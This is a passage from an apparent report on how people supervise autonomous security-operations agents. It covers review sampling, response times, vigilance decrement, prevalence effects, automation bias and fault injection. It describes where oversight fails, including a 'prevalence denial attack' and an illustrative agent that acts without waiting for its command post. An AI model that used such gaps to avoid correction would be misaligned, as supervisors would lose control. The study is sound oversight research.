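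Even a perfect reviewer would wait more than ten days, because the sample usually contains nothing to recognise. A sample of 500 alerts helps far more, but at five minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 42 hours of work a day. The targeted sample does as well in about eight hours a day, but the supervisor never sees the other 9,000 closed alerts. The review would miss a new fault that affected only those, so it makes sense to keep part of the sample random.

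Finding one wrong closure doesn't prove that the agent has started to malfunction, since a working agent also makes some mistakes. Suppose the agent normally makes 10 wrong closures a day and a fault doubles this to 20. With 100 random reviews a day, the reviewer would find an average of 2.1 wrong closures in a normal 30-day month and 4.2 in a month after the fault. Chance variation makes these hard to tell apart. The reviewer would find four or more in about 16% of normal months, and fewer than four in about 40% of months after the fault. Sampling at this rate can reveal a large rise in errors within weeks, but a small rise could take many months to establish.

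### Reports from outsiders

An organisation sometimes learns of a failure from a customer, a bank, the police or the attacker. Among the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the organisation itself found the first evidence in 52% of cases, an outside party reported it in 34%, and the attacker announced it in 14%. In ransomware cases, where the attacker wants payment, the attacker announced it in 44%. These figures cover serious attacks on organisations with all kinds of defences, so they don't show how often outsiders reveal a failure of an autonomous system.

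Reports from outsiders do not depend on the organisation's own logs or screens, so they can reveal failures that every internal channel has missed, but they tend to come late. According to coverage of Mandiant's report on longform.social, attackers had been inside for a median of 25 days when an outsider reported them, and nine days when the organisation found them itself. Outsiders are also unlikely to report an attack that does them no visible harm. In espionage cases, where attackers try to stay hidden, Mandiant found that the median time to discovery was 122 days.

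### The time available

Whether the supervisor acts in time depends on how long the whole response takes and how soon the harm occurs. A study for the NRC examined ways to estimate the probability that an operator needs more time than is available. Comparing the average times does not give this probability. Suppose a supervisor needs 10, 20 or 40 minutes to notice and stop a failure, and the harm occurs after 15, 30 or 60 minutes, with all nine combinations equally likely. The supervisor needs 23 minutes on average and has 35, but is too late in three of the nine combinations.

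A supervisor has almost no time to stop the software from wrongly isolating a healthy machine. Microsoft has published the timings of a real attack at QNET, a direct-selling company. Microsoft's software detected the attack at 09:23:20, selected the infected computer for isolation 102 seconds later, and completed the isolation 26 seconds after that. The SOC took no action during those 128 seconds. The speed was useful because the attack was real, but if the software had been mistaken, a supervisor watching the screen would have had 26 seconds to read the decision, see the error and cancel it. In practice, a supervisor can only shorten the disruption afterwards, by releasing the computer before the isolation ends automatically.

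Military designers expect people to have even less time. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) describes an imaginary agent that detects an intruder, requests instructions from its command post and stops waiting after about three seconds. Within half a minute it has blocked the intruder and shut down another defence agent that it classifies as compromised. The timings are only illustrative, but a supervisor at that command post would have no realistic chance to correct an error.

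When the software misses an attack, the attacker's speed determines how much time a supervisor has to intervene. Some criminal groups break in and then pass their access to another group. Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. No review of closed alerts could prevent a hand-over that fast. A supervisor who notices the attack later can still limit the damage, because many attackers stay for days or weeks. If Equifax's staff had noticed the 76-day attack on day 15, they could not have recovered the data already stolen, but the attackers would have had 61 fewer days to take more.

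The harm from a faulty update, like the one that crashed Windows machines in July 2024, depends on how quickly the update spreads. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) sets out a plan to release such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines. If only 1% of machines had received the faulty update in the first two hours, withdrawing it after 78 minutes would have protected the other 99%.

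Evidence can also be deleted during a long delay. Mandiant reports that intruders using a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed in networks for an average of 393 days, while organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days. A supervisor who discovers after a year that the defence system missed such an intruder can remove the program, but may never find out how they got in or what they took.

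## How time on watch and rarity affect detection

Time on watch and the rarity of failures both affect whether a supervisor notices a failure that shows on the screen. People detect fewer targets the longer they watch, which is called the vigilance decrement. They also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. A supervisor watching a system that nearly always works for a long shift faces both effects.

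Research on vigilance began after British radar operators in the Second World War started missing submarines after about half an hour of watching. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) describes how the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory. Observers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one a second, and pressed a button when it occasionally took two steps at once. The double steps were easy to see, yet detection fell by 10% in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour test.

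### Lower sensitivity or greater reluctance to report

A supervisor who catches fewer failures late in a shift may have become worse at telling a failing system from a working one (a fall in d′), or may still tell them apart as well as before but want stronger evidence before reporting a failure (a rise in c).

The false-alarm rate helps separate these explanations, which the hit rate alone cannot do. Suppose the supervisor from the earlier example, with 80% hits and 5% false alarms (d′ = 2.49, c = 0.40), drops to 69% hits by the end of the shift. If the false-alarm rate is still 5%, d′ has fallen to 2.14. If it has dropped to 2.3%, d′ is still 2.49 and only c has changed, rising to 0.75.

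Attention can also lapse altogether, so that the person is thinking about something else and any response is a guess. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley point out in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that lapses distort d′, because it assumes that every response is based on the evidence. In the earlier experiments they summarise, greater reluctance to report signals seems to explain most of the fall in hits, presumably because people learn during the watch that signals are rare. Sensitivity falls mainly when events come quickly and each one takes a lot of mental work.

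### Forty minutes of simulated network traffic

In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) tested whether the decrement also occurs in a security task. Their 24 volunteers came from the staff of a US Air Force base and the surrounding area. Each volunteer watched two columns of internet addresses and port numbers, which identify the communicating machines and services. At every update, a new entry appeared at the top of each column and the oldest dropped off the bottom. A signal was a new entry that exactly matched another in its column, and the volunteer had three seconds to respond by pressing the space bar. After 15 minutes of training with spoken feedback, the volunteers worked for 40 minutes without breaks or feedback.

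The researchers assigned six people at random to each of four conditions. The display updated either 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5% or 20% of updates contained a signal. The table gives the share of signals each group detected.

| Updates a minute | Updates with a signal | First 10 minutes | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 88% | 96% | 96% | 75% |
| 8 | 20% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 80% |
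| 16 | 5% | 60% | 60% | 58% | 44% |
| 16 | 20% | 77% | 78% | 77% | 78% |

Averaged over the four groups, detection stayed at about 80% for half an hour and then dropped to 69%. The speed of the display mattered more: detection was 89% at the slow rate and 66% at the fast one. When signals were rare, a volunteer missed about one signal every 20 minutes at the slow rate and about seven at the fast rate. Doubling the flow of information multiplied the misses nearly eightfold. In a pilot test, people could not do the task effectively at 24 updates a minute.

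Rarity made no difference at the slow rate, where both groups averaged 89% detection. At the fast rate, detection was 77% when signals were common and 56% when they were rare. The overall effects of time and speed were statistically clear, but the effect of rarity and its dependence on speed were both borderline.

Some of these percentages are based on very few signals. In the group with slow updates and rare signals, each person saw about four signals in ten minutes, or about 24 across all six people. The fall from 96% to 75% is therefore a fall from 23 detections to 18. One or two inattentive volunteers could have caused most of that fall.

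The experiment also can't show whether the volunteers lost sensitivity or became more reluctant to respond. False alarms made up less than 1% of responses, and the researchers did not analyse them. If the false-alarm rate had fallen from 1% to 0.4% during the watch, greater reluctance to respond would explain the whole drop in hits. At the fast rate, that would be a drop from about three false alarms in 20 minutes to about one.

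Sawyer and colleagues acknowledged that software could have found the matching entries. They defended the task as a model of the period after a new kind of attack appears, when people have to look for it themselves until someone writes a detection rule. They recommended limiting watches to 30 minutes, but this advice rests on one drop in the last ten minutes of one experiment. *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2014), an earlier conference paper, apparently describes the same experiment, so the two papers count as a single result.

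An earlier Air Force study that Guidetti and colleagues review provides some independent support. In it, 20 military and civilian cyber defenders watched for three memorised addresses and for a traffic graph that crossed a red line, and their performance also declined during 40-minute sessions. The same review cites a survey in which active-duty defenders worked about ten and a half hours a day, so a 40-minute laboratory session gives little idea of how they perform late in a shift.

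### Tasks in which performance did not fall

Other security-themed experiments have found no decline, or even an improvement. In *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) built the Western Australian Cyber Defense Task to resemble a modern SOC more closely. Their 25 participants came from a security research cooperative and a group of trainee government analysts, and averaged five or six years' experience. Each worked on three screens at once. On the left, they watched for flickering icons that meant someone had opened a decoy file. In the centre, they rated a queue of alerts using priorities they had memorised. On the right, they watched bar charts and reported any address whose alert count crossed a threshold.

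Each participant completed two one-hour trials. In the static trial, the task stayed at its hardest setting. In the dynamic trial, it began at the easiest setting and became steadily harder. As it did, the icons flickered faster and were more difficult to see, signals on the left screen arrived up to twice as often, and more bars were close to their thresholds. Performance was the number of correct responses as a percentage of all hits, misses and false alarms. It rose over the hour in the static trial and fell in the dynamic trial. In each trial, 24 of the 25 participants followed the average pattern.

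The decline in the dynamic trials is weak evidence of a vigilance decrement, because the task was getting harder. Even a person with steady attention would have done worse at the end, when the icons flickered almost too fast for people to see the flicker. The static trials are a fairer test of time on watch, and performance in them improved, although Guidetti and colleagues had predicted a decline in both. Practice may explain the improvement, since participants were still learning an unfamiliar system, and the variety of the work may have kept them alert. Some of the icons, alerts and bars always needed attention, whereas a supervisor watching software that does the triage itself, like the administrators whom Emge saw chatting, would not always have something to attend to.

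Gyles and colleagues ran a larger and simpler experiment online. They told participants to imagine they were security officers and showed them four numbers every 1.5 seconds, each representing the activity on one server. Normal activity averaged 490 and malicious activity 510, with enough random variation that the two overlapped. Participants had to judge whether the four numbers together looked malicious, and 20% of the sets were malicious. The researchers analysed data from 180 people, who each did the task for 12 minutes.

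The hit rate fell by about one percentage point between the first four minutes and the last four, which could easily be chance. A statistical model suggested that there were small changes in opposite directions. The estimated share of trials on which attention lapsed rose from 5% to 7%, and participants who lapsed became less likely to guess "malicious", which lowered the hit rate by about a point. The other participants became slightly more accurate in estimating the average of the four numbers, which raised it by about a point. The model showed no sign that people had become more reluctant to report. The instructions had given them a clear rule that values above 500 were usually malicious.

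Twelve minutes is short, but other studies have found large declines almost as quickly. Gyles and colleagues cite one in which the hit rate fell by about 35 points from the first six minutes to the next six. Participants compared pairs of digits, and at most 2% of trials contained a signal. In another, where at most 10% of trials contained a signal, several versions of the task produced drops of 10 points or more over 40 minutes. The experiments differed in other ways too, but the results suggest that performance falls faster when signals are rarer.

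The Air Force figures fit this pattern. Between the third and last ten-minute periods, detection fell by 21 and 15 points in the two groups with rare signals. In the two groups with common signals, it fell by 8 points in one and did not fall in the other. With six people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, long watches put supervisors of reliable systems at more risk than busy analysts.

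### Rare attacks among ordinary emails

In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants did simulated office work that involved handling 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. They were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell along a roughly logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. On such a curve, each halving of the attack rate lowers accuracy by the same number of percentage points, so going from 2% to 1% lowers it as much as going from 20% to 10%.

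The participants were 33 students, according to the security company Kaspersky, which wrote about the experiment. Each student in the 1% group would have received only three attacks. If the groups were equal in size, the result for rare attacks is based on about 33 malicious emails. In Sawyer (2015), a doctoral dissertation, more frequent targets also led to higher accuracy in simulations of driving, cyberattack and battlefield decisions. Researchers have found a similar effect with rare weapons in X-ray screening. It is therefore better established that a prevalence effect exists than how large it is in security work.

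Sawyer and Hancock describe a paradox of automation in which the more attacks the software stops, the rarer the remaining ones become and the more likely people are to miss them. Whether attacks become rarer among the alerts depends on what the software removes. Suppose 10,000 alerts include 100 real attacks, or 1%. If the software blocks 90 of the attacks before they raise an alert, 10 attacks remain among 9,910 alerts, and the rate drops to 0.1%. If it instead closes 9,000 of the harmless alerts, all 100 attacks remain among 1,000 alerts, and the rate rises to 10%.

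A triage agent makes real attacks more common among the alerts it escalates and rarer among those it closes. In Tsegai and colleagues' test of AIDA, 95% of the alerts that the agent escalated were real attacks, compared with 0.7% of those it closed. A supervisor looking for attacks the agent missed would have to search the closed alerts, where attacks are rare. The supervisor may also check less often because the agent is usually right, which is a separate problem from failing to spot a mistake while looking.

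### How false alerts teach people to ignore real ones

When a rule has raised hundreds of alerts and all were harmless, an analyst may start closing that type on sight or write a filter that hides it. Security staff call this alert fatigue, but it comes as much from learning from past alerts as from tiredness. A rested analyst at the start of a shift will ignore the same alerts while still reading other types carefully, so shorter watches would not cure it.

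The analyst's lesson can be reasonable but still dangerous. Suppose a rule has produced 500 false alerts in a row. If 1 in 100 of its alerts were real, the chance of such a run would be less than 1%, so the analyst can be fairly sure that real ones are rarer than that. But if 1 in 1,000 were real, the chance would be about 61%. The run is therefore compatible with an occasional real attack, which an analyst who ignores all the rule's alerts would miss.

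A supervisor can learn to ignore warnings about the defence system in the same way. If a log source triggers a delay warning after every software update, staff learn that the delay always clears by itself. When the source later stops for good, the first warning looks the same. Staff could learn the same habit from a missing-data alarm that goes off every public holiday. The laboratory tasks could not show this, because their participants had no long history with different kinds of warning and knew that every real signal mattered to their score.

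Attackers could exploit both effects. Sawyer and colleagues describe a "prevalence denial attack", in which an intruder floods the network with activity that the software flags but that people can easily recognise as harmless. This increases the number of alerts and lowers the share that are real. In the Air Force experiment, detection was lowest when updates were fast and signals were rare. If an agent handled triage, analysts would not have to review most of the false alerts, provided that the agent did not also start closing alerts about the real attack.

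### Failures far rarer than 1%

Sawyer and colleagues thought that the real share of emails that were attacks was probably well below the 5% in their experiment. A well-built defence system may fail even more rarely. Such low rates are hard to study because each participant needs enough signals to produce a meaningful score. At a rate of 0.1%, fewer than a third of participants would see an attack among 300 emails. Each would need to handle about 10,000 emails to see ten attacks.

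Extending the logarithmic curve below 1% is risky. If it held, detection would fall by as many points between 1% and 0.1% as it does between 10% and 1%. But it cannot hold indefinitely, because at a low enough rate it would predict detection below zero. The experiment doesn't show where the curve flattens out.

Signal detection theory offers another way to estimate what rarity might do. It gives the threshold that would keep a supervisor's total cost of mistakes as low as possible:

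c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

In this formula, p is the share of hours in which the system is failing, and ln is the natural logarithm. As p falls, c rises, so even an ideal supervisor would demand stronger evidence. The hit rate is the area under the bell curve below d′/2 − c. The table shows the results for the supervisor with a d′ of 2.49, for the same supervisor when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and for a colleague with a much clearer display and a d′ of 4.

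| Hours with a failure | Hit rate, d′ 2.49, equal costs | Hit rate, d′ 2.49, a miss costs 100 times more | Hit rate, d′ 4, equal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 99% | 95% |
| 5% | 52% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | 27% | 89% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 63% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.7% | 27% | 38% |

In the second column, the hit rate falls from 75% to less than 1%, although the supervisor's ability to tell a failing system from a working one stays the same. The calculations assume an ideal observer who knows how rare failures are, and real people probably adjust their thresholds less. The volunteers with slow updates in the Air Force experiment did equally well at 5% and 20%. Still, the table suggests that a supervisor can have a poor hit rate for rare failures without being careless or tired.

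Treating misses as far more serious greatly improves detection, but the false alarms take time to investigate. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the supervisor in the third column would raise about 15 false alarms in every 1,000 hours and catch 0.63 real failures, or about 24 false alarms for each failure caught. Colleagues who had to investigate them might soon start ignoring the supervisor's reports. At this rate, clearer evidence improves detection about as much, with fewer false alarms.

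A supervisor has more than one chance to notice a long failure. With a 6% chance of noticing in each hour, the supervisor would have a 92% chance of noticing within 40 hours if the hours were independent. They probably aren't, since someone who has accepted a quiet queue as normal at nine o'clock will tend to accept it again at ten. People in the experiments also had to spot something that appeared on a screen, whereas the sign of a lost log source is that entries stop appearing. The experiments give no direct estimate of how well people notice missing entries.

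Rarity also complicates any test that uses injected faults, because the test makes failures more common. Suppose a system really fails twice a year and testers add one fault a week. Supervisors then face 54 failures a year instead of two. If they learn from experience to expect them, they will probably catch a larger share, and their score will overstate how well supervisors would do in a SOC that runs no tests. The score is more realistic if the tests are permanent and supervisors can't tell injected faults from real ones, because the higher rate is then part of their normal work. Sawyer and colleagues suggest adding artificial signals to make signals more frequent and so improve detection, but they warn that this also leads to more false alarms.

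## Why supervisors stop checking reliable systems

Failures are harder to recognise on the screen when they are rare. A long run of correct decisions can also lead supervisors to stop looking at the screen (complacency), or to believe the system rather than the evidence when they do look (automation bias).

### Complacency and automation bias in a SOC

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants. An analyst might open 50 of the triage agent's closed alerts every morning when her employer first installs the agent. The agent is nearly always right and she has other work, so six months later she opens only five. A colleague then mistakenly teaches the agent to trust a company whose mailbox an attacker has taken over. The agent wrongly closes the resulting alerts, and she doesn't happen to open any of them.

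Automation bias can affect even an analyst who opens the alert. For example, an alert might concern a message that asks for a password and comes from an address he has never seen, but he accepts the agent's explanation that it is a routine invitation from a known supplier. Researchers call this an error of commission, because he followed wrong advice. He would make an error of omission if he saw a strange login in the logs and ignored it because the system had raised no alert.

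Whether a supervisor intervenes in time depends on five probabilities. Complacency and automation bias affect two of these: complacency lowers the chance that supervisors look, and automation bias mainly lowers the chance that they recognise what they see. Compulsory reviews might make supervisors look more often without making them more likely to recognise a failure. After an error of omission, such as when one of Emge's administrators missed a failure, it is hard to tell complacency from automation bias.

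### When fewer checks make sense

Checking takes time, so it is reasonable to check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one. A simple model shows how much less. Let k be the cost of one check, T the number of days between checks, λ the number of new failures per day and h the harm that an undetected failure does per day. As with periodic test signals, a failure lasts T/2 days on average if every check finds any failure present, and the total cost per day is roughly

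k/T + λhT/2

The first term is the cost of checking and the second is the harm from failures that nobody has found yet. The total is lowest when

T = √(2k/λh)

If a check costs $50 in staff time, an undetected failure costs $1,000 a day and a new failure appears every 100 days, the interval between checks that minimises total cost is about 3.2 days. If the vendor improves the system so that it fails only once in 400 days, the best interval becomes 6.3 days, so a system that is four times as reliable justifies half as many checks. A supervisor who moves from twice-weekly to weekly checks is responding sensibly to the improvement. Moving to monthly checks would be complacent, because it would bring the total cost to about $39 a day, compared with $16 at the best interval.

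Real supervisors don't know λ and have to estimate it from experience, which is misleading when failures are silent. A SOC manager interviewed by Thurner and colleagues predicted that reviews would disappear because people would skip one after the tool had been working, nothing would seem to go wrong, and they would skip the next.

Checking the agent also takes time that the supervisor could spend on other work. During a real attack, that other work matters far more than usual, so even an ideal supervisor would check the agent less.

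### The flight-simulation experiments

The classic evidence on complacency comes from people who had to watch automation while doing other work. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) covers 40 people across two experiments, who performed a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), details what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults.

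Each participant used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. Meanwhile, software monitored four temperature and pressure gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge drifted from its normal position. Usually the software turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. The researchers had told participants that the software was not completely reliable and that participants were responsible for catching the faults it missed.

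For some participants, the software caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

Both groups had spotted faults equally well when they did the whole job by hand, and their detection rates did not differ significantly in the first block with automation. In every later block, the variable-reliability group detected significantly more of the software's failures. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block and stayed high, while the constant group's rate remained low. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. The constant group then improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

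Among the participants with constant reliability, those whose software missed seven faults per block did no better than those whose software missed two. The rarity of failures therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, although the subgroups were so small that a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that people form an opinion of a device when they first use it, and that the opinion hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. Software whose performance varies gives them a reason to keep watching.

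When people only had to watch the gauges, however, they detected failures very efficiently, and the reliability of the automation made no difference, according to the 1993 paper. The gauges were therefore clear enough to read, and participants in the other condition probably missed failures because the joystick and fuel tasks took their attention.

Another experiment in the 1992 report used faults that were harder to see. The software took over one of the three tasks and occasionally made small errors, such as letting the target drift or switching off a pump late. Participants did the other two tasks by hand and afterwards reported any errors they had noticed. They reported 50% of the errors in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. Each figure comes from six people, who had to remember the errors until the researchers asked.

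The SOC software on sale today probably makes fewer mistakes than the one in eight in these simulations, and its failures can last for weeks, which gives a supervisor many more chances to notice than a gauge that resets after ten seconds. But the green light resembles a dashboard that looks healthy during a silent failure, and an analyst who works through a queue while a triage agent runs in the background is in much the same position as the people with the joystick. A supervisor with no other duties may still miss failures, since Emge's administrators found other things to do. The simulation sessions lasted half an hour, whereas a SOC shift is long enough for the vigilance decrement to set in.

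### Whether a missed failure proves complacency

Suppose a supervisor checks the system every 6.3 days, the best interval in the example above, and a failure begins an hour after one of the checks. The failure will last for almost a week even though the supervisor checked as often as was worthwhile, and an investigator may wrongly conclude that the supervisor was careless. Investigators cannot use a missed failure to prove poor monitoring unless somebody has first worked out how often a good supervisor would have checked.

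Researchers in the flight-simulation experiments measured detection and inferred from it that people had stopped monitoring properly. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson examined that inference by modelling the best way to divide attention in a multi-task flight simulation. They assigned penalties to departures from this ideal and applied the model to previously published data. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation incurred higher penalties, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. Complacency should grow as people get used to a reliable system, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor performance.

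Their result casts more doubt on the explanation than on the finding. Participants still missed failures and fell short of the best strategy. In the model, that strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so good software could not have justified checking less often. The square-root formula gives a different answer because it describes a situation in which reliability determines how many failures there are to find. An organisation therefore can't take its optimal checking rate from a flight-simulator study. It has to estimate its own from the cost of a review, the likely number of failures and the harm they would do, and then compare the estimate with how often supervisors open closed alerts.

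### Wrong advice and missing advice

A system that has worked well for a long time can fail by giving wrong advice or by giving none. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared these two kinds of failure in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process, some without help and others with an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid either gave a wrong diagnosis or disappeared.

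While the aid was correct, it made people faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. When it disappeared, they took longer and became somewhat less accurate, which Wickens and colleagues attributed to complacency. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People whose aid had disappeared at least knew they had to find the answer themselves, whereas those given a wrong diagnosis had an answer in front of them.

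Missing advice in a SOC isn't always so obvious. If the triage agent stops and untriaged alerts pile up, the analyst is in a similar position to the participants whose aid disappeared. But a lost log source creates no backlog for the analyst to notice. The experiment therefore does not show that supervisors will cope better with lost input than with wrong verdicts.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed both lines of research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one, as in the flight simulation. They reported that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also said that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects teams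 as well as individuals.

If these claims are right, an organisation cannot solve the problem by hiring experienced analysts, reminding them to be careful or having a second person check. The phrase "simple practice" leaves open whether training in which the system visibly fails would work better. Later studies, some of which tested people on tasks from their own jobs, also give reason to question the claim about experts.

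### Security analysts who received wrong verdicts

One of these later studies, Bono's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), tested security analysts directly. Bono ran the experiment for Microsoft on the phishing version of its triage agent. He recruited 167 professional analysts from outside the company and gave each 25 real emails to classify as malicious or not. One randomly chosen group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and could open its explanation, while a control group of 52 saw neither.

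The agent had classified all the emails in the collection correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some of the verdicts and attaching a plausible explanation to each. For example, he took the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message and attached it to a malicious email that imitated one. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email that the agent called harmless and one harmless email that it called malicious. Bono told the advice group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which matched the accuracy of the verdicts in the queue.

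The table shows what share of analysts called each kind of email malicious.

| Agent's verdict | The email was really | Analysts with the advice | Analysts without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |

When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who had its advice (roughly 26 of 56) missed the email, compared with 17% of those who did not (roughly 9 of 52). A gap this wide would be very unlikely if the advice had no effect (p = 0.001). When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, its advice had no statistically significant effect.

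For the emails that the agent called harmless, its advice had little effect on how well analysts could tell malicious emails from harmless ones, but it made them demand much stronger evidence before they contradicted the agent. In signal detection terms, d′, which measures the ability to tell the two apart, was 1.34 in the control group and 1.18 in the group with advice. The criterion, which is higher when people need more evidence to call an email malicious, was −0.28 in the control group and 0.49 in the group with advice. These values are approximate because they combine the answers of many people.

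Whether the analysts relied on the agent too much depends on how much harm a missed malicious email does. Bono awarded four points for each malicious email correctly identified and one for each harmless email. On the 20 emails that the agent called harmless, the analysts with advice would have scored 18.5 points on average and the control group 15.7. Accepting every verdict would have scored 19, so by this measure the analysts with advice contradicted the agent slightly too often. The control group would have scored higher than the group with advice only if catching a malicious email had been worth more than about 14 times as much as clearing a harmless one. It may well be worth that much in a SOC, where one missed message can lead to a ransomware attack. This threshold would be higher if the agent made fewer mistakes, rising to around 100 times at the error rate of about one in 145 that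 Tsegai and colleagues found for AIDA.

Bono concluded that showing analysts the emails that the agent has judged harmless has little benefit, because they are likely to agree with it. This supports the product's existing practice of closing such emails without review. But analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict still caught 54% of the attacks it had missed, and without review they would have caught none. The better argument for closing the emails is that it saves the time analysts would spend on the harmless ones.

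The comparison is flawed because analysts with the advice saw all the emails with "malicious" verdicts first, whereas the control group saw the emails in random order. Some of the difference could come from the order, since an analyst who has just seen a run of attacks may relax when the emails start to look harmless. A third group had the sorted queue without the verdicts and could have shown whether the order mattered, but Bono compared the responses to wrong verdicts only between the other two groups. Microsoft also sells the agent, although a vendor would be unlikely to want a result in which the agent's advice made analysts miss more attacks.

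The experiment measured automation bias, not complacency, because every analyst had to give a verdict on every email. It also covered only 25 emails, with an agent the analysts had not used before. A supervisor who has seen the agent succeed for a year might trust it more, and would be free to leave the email unopened.

### Experience, effort and attitudes to AI

Other recent evidence suggests that experts are somewhat less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews experiments with AI systems that give reasons for their output. Nine of the studies found automation bias. The four that did not had all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and three similar studies found only weak evidence of bias. Many of the studies that found clear bias had used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly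 and had no stake in the answer. The survey suggests that much of the bias may arise because participants had little incentive to review the advice properly.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer after it contradicted their own. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make such switches more common, but the resulting errors were larger. Because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, the experts must have given in to its advice in more than 7% of the cases where it was wrong. They also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst reading alerts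 that an agent has already closed has not first judged them alone.

Bono's analysts were experts doing a familiar task with money at stake, yet wrong verdicts still misled many of them. This result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view better than the survey's. Overall, the evidence suggests that expertise reduces automation bias in some settings but does not remove it.

A much larger experiment also casts doubt on the idea that incentives are enough. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers varied the quality of the first three suggestions, whether participants had to supply a correction when they flagged an error, and whether accuracy earned a bonus. The bonus had no consistent effect. Participants who had to supply corrections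 made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else measured, and sceptics found more errors than enthusiasts. A review by MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, quotes an earlier study that also linked complacency to personality.

These participants were members of the public reading tables, so the size of the effects may not carry over to security staff. But the finding about effort describes a situation that analysts face. Agreeing with a triage agent takes no action, while disagreeing means reclassifying the alert, perhaps writing feedback, and then investigating a possible attack.

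### What SOC staff say and what they do

When Thurner and colleagues asked practitioners to rate five risks of using language models, almost all gave over-reliance the highest rating, above hallucination (the model's tendency to make things up). They blamed people more than the technology, citing time pressure, exhaustion, inexperience and a feeling of being less responsible for a decision shared with a machine. One engineer pointed out that a model can give sound reasoning for a wrong answer, so its explanations may increase trust when they should not. The false explanations in Bono's experiment were of this kind.

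A few practitioners admitted they did not always check a model's output. The others may have been more careful, or they may have been less candid, since people tend to overstate how thoroughly they check. The researchers also put over-reliance on the list themselves and defined it as a loss of necessary oversight, which may have encouraged high ratings.

Records of actual work are harder to interpret than they first appear. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent about 14 months in a university's security operations centre and built an AI assistant that investigates alerts and drafts reports. In the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use it on real alerts. In more than 90% of cases, they reused its output in the report that closed the alert.

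Complacent analysts would produce a high rate of reuse, but so would careful analysts with a good assistant. Banstola and colleagues designed the reports to be easy to verify, laying out the evidence as an analyst would and later adding screenshots of each lookup. They believe that this is why analysts adopted the assistant. They did not plant any errors, so nobody knows how many the analysts would have caught. The most frequent users saved an estimated 30–50% of the time they said an alert took by hand, but this could be because the assistant gathered evidence faster or because the analysts read less of it.

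## How to inject faults into a defence system

One way to test how carefully analysts check a system is to plant errors for them to find. Engineers developed this method, called fault injection, to test whether a computer's built-in safeguards, such as a spare processor that takes over from a broken one, work when a part fails. In a security operations centre (SOC), the method tests the analysts, who act as the safeguard.

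### Faults, activity, readings and measures

Waiting for real faults takes too long. Benso and Di Carlo point out in *The Art of Fault Injection* (2011) that a dependable system can run for years between failures. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of AI agents that work in groups, adds that some faults are too dangerous or too dependent on timing to reproduce by watching a live system.

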